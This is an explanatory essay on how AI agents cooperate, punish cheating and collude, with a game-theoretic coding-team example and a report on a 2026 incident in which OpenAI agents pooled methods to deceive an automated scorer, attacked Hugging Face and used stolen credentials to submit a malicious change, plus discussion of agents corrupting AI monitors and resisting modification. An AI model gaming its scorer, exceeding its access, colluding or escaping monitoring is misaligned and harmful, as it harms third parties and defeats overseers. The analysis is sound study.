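Operators can also change what an agent wants. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that trainers can modify an AI's utility function in response to what it has done, which most economic models don't allow for. A later penalty may therefore fall on an agent with different aims from the one that cheated. But an agent that knows about this may want to avoid modification, so the prospect of it could deter cheating. The agenda also includes the question of what operators would gain and lose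 by training agents to be myopic, with a discount factor δ at or near zero. Such agents might be less inclined to seek power, but they would also ignore any threat of punishment in the next period.

An operator can create most of the conditions that punishment requires by giving agents permanent names, keeping a shared log and assigning the same team to job after job. It can also remove those conditions unintentionally, for example by clearing all memory between jobs to protect customers' data.

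### Five agents on one project

Suppose an operator runs five coding agents on a series of jobs, and in each job every agent writes one part of a program. An agent's score is 55% of the mark for its own part plus 45% of the mark for the whole program. At the end of each job, each agent can either test the shared code, which adds 3 to the program's mark, or polish its own part, which adds 3 to that part's mark and nothing to the program's.

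An agent that polishes instead of testing gains

0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 3 = 0.3,

whatever the others do. If all five polish, the program loses 15 marks, and each agent's score is lower by

0.45 × 15 − 0.55 × 3 = 5.1.

The threat that everyone will stop testing therefore deters cheating if δ is at least 0.3/(0.3 + 5.1), or about 0.06. If the agents care as much about later jobs as about this one, δ is the chance that the same five will work together again with a record of what happened. If an operator gives the team another job 90% of the time but keeps the record only 20% of the time, δ is 0.18, which is still about three times the minimum.

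But the others may not notice that one agent skipped its testing, since the program loses only 3 marks. If they notice with probability p and never accuse anyone wrongly, the requirement becomes δ ≥ g/(g + pL), where g is the temptation and L is the loss per job. Some jobs may also be more tempting. The table includes a rare job on which polishing would add 10 marks to an agent's own part instead of 3.

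| | Temptation | Minimum δ if the others always notice | Minimum δ if they notice one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Rare tempting job | 4.15 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

With a δ of 0.18, the agents can police themselves only on ordinary jobs where they can see each other's work.

The agents might also fail to carry out the threat. All five would rather go back to testing, and agents that can exchange messages could easily agree to do so. A narrower punishment avoids this problem. Suppose a colleague reviews each agent's part on every job, which adds 2 to the mark for that part and 1 to the program's. A colleague that refuses can use the time to add half a mark to its own part. Refusing lowers the cheat's payoff by 1.55 and the colleague's by only 0.175. The colleague would still rather do the review, so the team needs a rule that an agent that reviews a cheat's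 work anyway will miss its own next review. To deter an agent from breaking that rule and skipping its testing on the same job, δ must be at least 0.31, which is higher than it is for the agents in the example.

Whether such a team can police itself depends on how much an agent gains by cheating, how much the others can take from it, how much they lose by doing so, how likely they are to notice, and how likely they are to meet again with the record intact. The operator influences all of these and could also change the scores. If the two marks had equal weight, no agent would gain by skipping the tests on an ordinary job. To remove the temptation on the rare job as well, the operator would have to know that such jobs occur and reduce the weight on an agent's own part to 23%.

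### Whether close agents need enforcement

One can expect nearly aligned agents to need very little enforcement, since any cheating that tempts them does little damage. The efficiency theorem that Povey credits to Bernheim and Stark supports this view, although it is about altruism between people. In the AI literature, Hammond and colleagues come close to it when they classify failures between such agents as miscoordination.

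Such agents will probably also be unable to enforce the cooperation they do need. Bernheim and Stark's warning that altruists are reluctant to punish suggests this, as does Povey's theorem, although these too are about people. The argument seems stronger for AI agents, because a punisher may damage its own project, the agent that cheated may no longer exist by the next job, and the remaining temptations to cheat may be rare or hard to see.

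Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, focuses more on how much enforcement firms need than on whether agents can supply it. He argues that firms must ensure that their human and AI agents serve the organisation's objectives instead of narrow self-interest. He suggests rules like those Elinor Ostrom found in communities that successfully manage a shared resource. Such rules would build enforcement into the organisation's design, so it wouldn't depend on one agent's willingness to punish another.

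In the example of the five coding agents, almost any chance of working together again is enough to sustain cooperation on an ordinary job, if the agents can see each other's work. The optimistic view is therefore right about ordinary jobs, while the pessimistic view is right about the rare ones.

### What 1,200 OpenAI agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI put tens of thousands of AI agents through a cybersecurity test. OpenAI meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board in about five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the messages and about 1,300 transcripts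 of the agents' work.

Each of these agents had its own task and expected its own score, and nobody had designed them to share payoffs. But many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they wanted a general way to deceive the automated scorer. Their interests in finding one were nearly the same, because a method that worked for one agent would work for all, and an agent lost little by sharing what it found.

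The agents cooperated extensively. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agent free-riding by working only on its own task while encouraging others to do the work that benefits everyone. Agents did prefer work that would help with their own task, and a few worked on little else. Explicit trades of help for help made up a very small part of the message traffic.

A shared aim explains much of this. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By its classification, 97 were interested in the scorer, which would have helped them as well as the others, and only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

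Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chance of passing. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who was struck by this "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. But the organisers often looked for volunteers with little of their computing budget left, and several volunteers believed their attempt had already failed. Such volunteers gave up very little, so they had little reason to refuse.

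Agents were less willing to take part in experiments when they had more to lose. One agent proposed a type of experiment that many others then tried, but it cancelled its own version minutes before finishing its task because the risk to its score seemed greater than the benefit. Another agent promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A colleague urged it, without making a threat, to keep its word, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result could help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent's reasoning suggests that it went ahead, though the investigators couldn't confirm this.

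These agents volunteered near the end of a budget, whereas the theory predicts that selfish players stop cooperating when they have no future together. A threat could hardly have influenced the agents, since they were about to stop running anyway. Concern for the others, or a trained habit of helping, is a better explanation. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

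The agents also made rules. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. When a shared file disappeared and its owner was silent, a colleague announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner later thanked the colleague. Other agents ignored the rules or followed them only in form. One gave its colleagues about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal before going ahead. Another agent noticed that many others were violating a hold but decided to respect it. An agent whose work was overwritten despite a hold decided to restore the work and post a veto. In these cases of cooperation, the agents complained or repaired the damage but did not penalise anyone.

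The agents had some of what sanctions require. They signed their messages with names, and the investigators found that each name usually referred to the same agent throughout. Messages stayed on the board even when a technical reset wiped an agent's recent memory. One agent that was running out of budget passed its notes to another that had the same task and much more budget left.

Anyone could post under any name, so the name on a message did not prove who had sent it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages in the period the investigators studied. At least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

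The agents' future together was short and uncertain. For reasons the investigators don't know, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment on July 12, including all eleven that the investigators' AI model had identified as the main coordinators of the attack.

This is good evidence that agents with a common aim can cooperate on a large scale without first building a system of punishment. It is weaker evidence about how they would behave if they could gain by cheating, because they gave up so little by sharing information. The investigators also relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, and they warn that this may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

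In a second case that looks similar, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports about 18,000 posts on public websites by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a timed task that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the posts to ask for answers and pool results. The analysis is preliminary, and because it rests only on the posts, it can't establish why the agents helped each other.

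### Teamwork and collusion

Idowu and colleagues define collusion as undesired cooperation. They find it is favoured among self-interested players when the group is fairly small and interacts repeatedly, members can observe each other, mutual gains are clear, barriers keep newcomers out, cheats face credible punishment, and outside monitoring is weak. Apart from weak outside monitoring, these conditions could also describe a good team. An operator that gives its agents lasting names, a shared log and a long period of working together therefore makes them better at enforcing both the agreements it wants and those it doesn't.

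Taking these things away also weakens both collusion and useful cooperation. If the operator wipes memories after every job, colluding agents can't punish a defector, but the five coding agents can't punish one that skips its tests either. Idowu and colleagues warn that penalizing every form of coordination could likewise make agents too cautious to cooperate legitimately, and that current detection methods don't reliably distinguish legitimate cooperation from collusion.

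Idowu and colleagues also suggest a leniency programme for AI agents, like those used against cartels. The first agent to report a collusive arrangement would be rewarded and the others penalised. Nearly shared payoffs would weaken this scheme, because reporting a collusive partner is a form of cheating, and sharing payoffs reduces the temptation to cheat. If reporting gains an agent 1 and costs its partner 3, the temptation to report disappears at a sharing weight of 1/4, as the temptation to refuse help does in the donation game. At α = 0.4, the reward would have to be more than twice as large to make reporting worthwhile.

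The OpenAI agents cooperated without relying on threats. If they are typical, preventing colluding agents from punishing each other may not be enough to stop the collusion. An operator would then do better to remove their reason to collude, for example by not setting tasks that are impossible to pass honestly, or to penalise collusion from outside. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and co-authors in which pricing programs learned to collude. A large enough penalty for charging more than the market average reduced collusion almost to zero.

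Outside monitoring is harder when the monitor is an AI model. AISI notes that some safety proposals depend on independent AI models watching each other, and asks what "independent" would have to mean for these proposals to work. It also suggests that AI agents may be able to show each other part of their code or reasoning, which would let them make commitments that people can't. If an agent could prove in advance that it will punish cheating, the threat would no longer depend on its willingness to punish when the time comes, which is the weak point for nearly aligned partners. But the agent could also use such a proof to hold a monitor to a corrupt bargain.

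METR's investigators faced a mild version of the monitoring problem. They analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents involved. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy, reviewing the same episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change.
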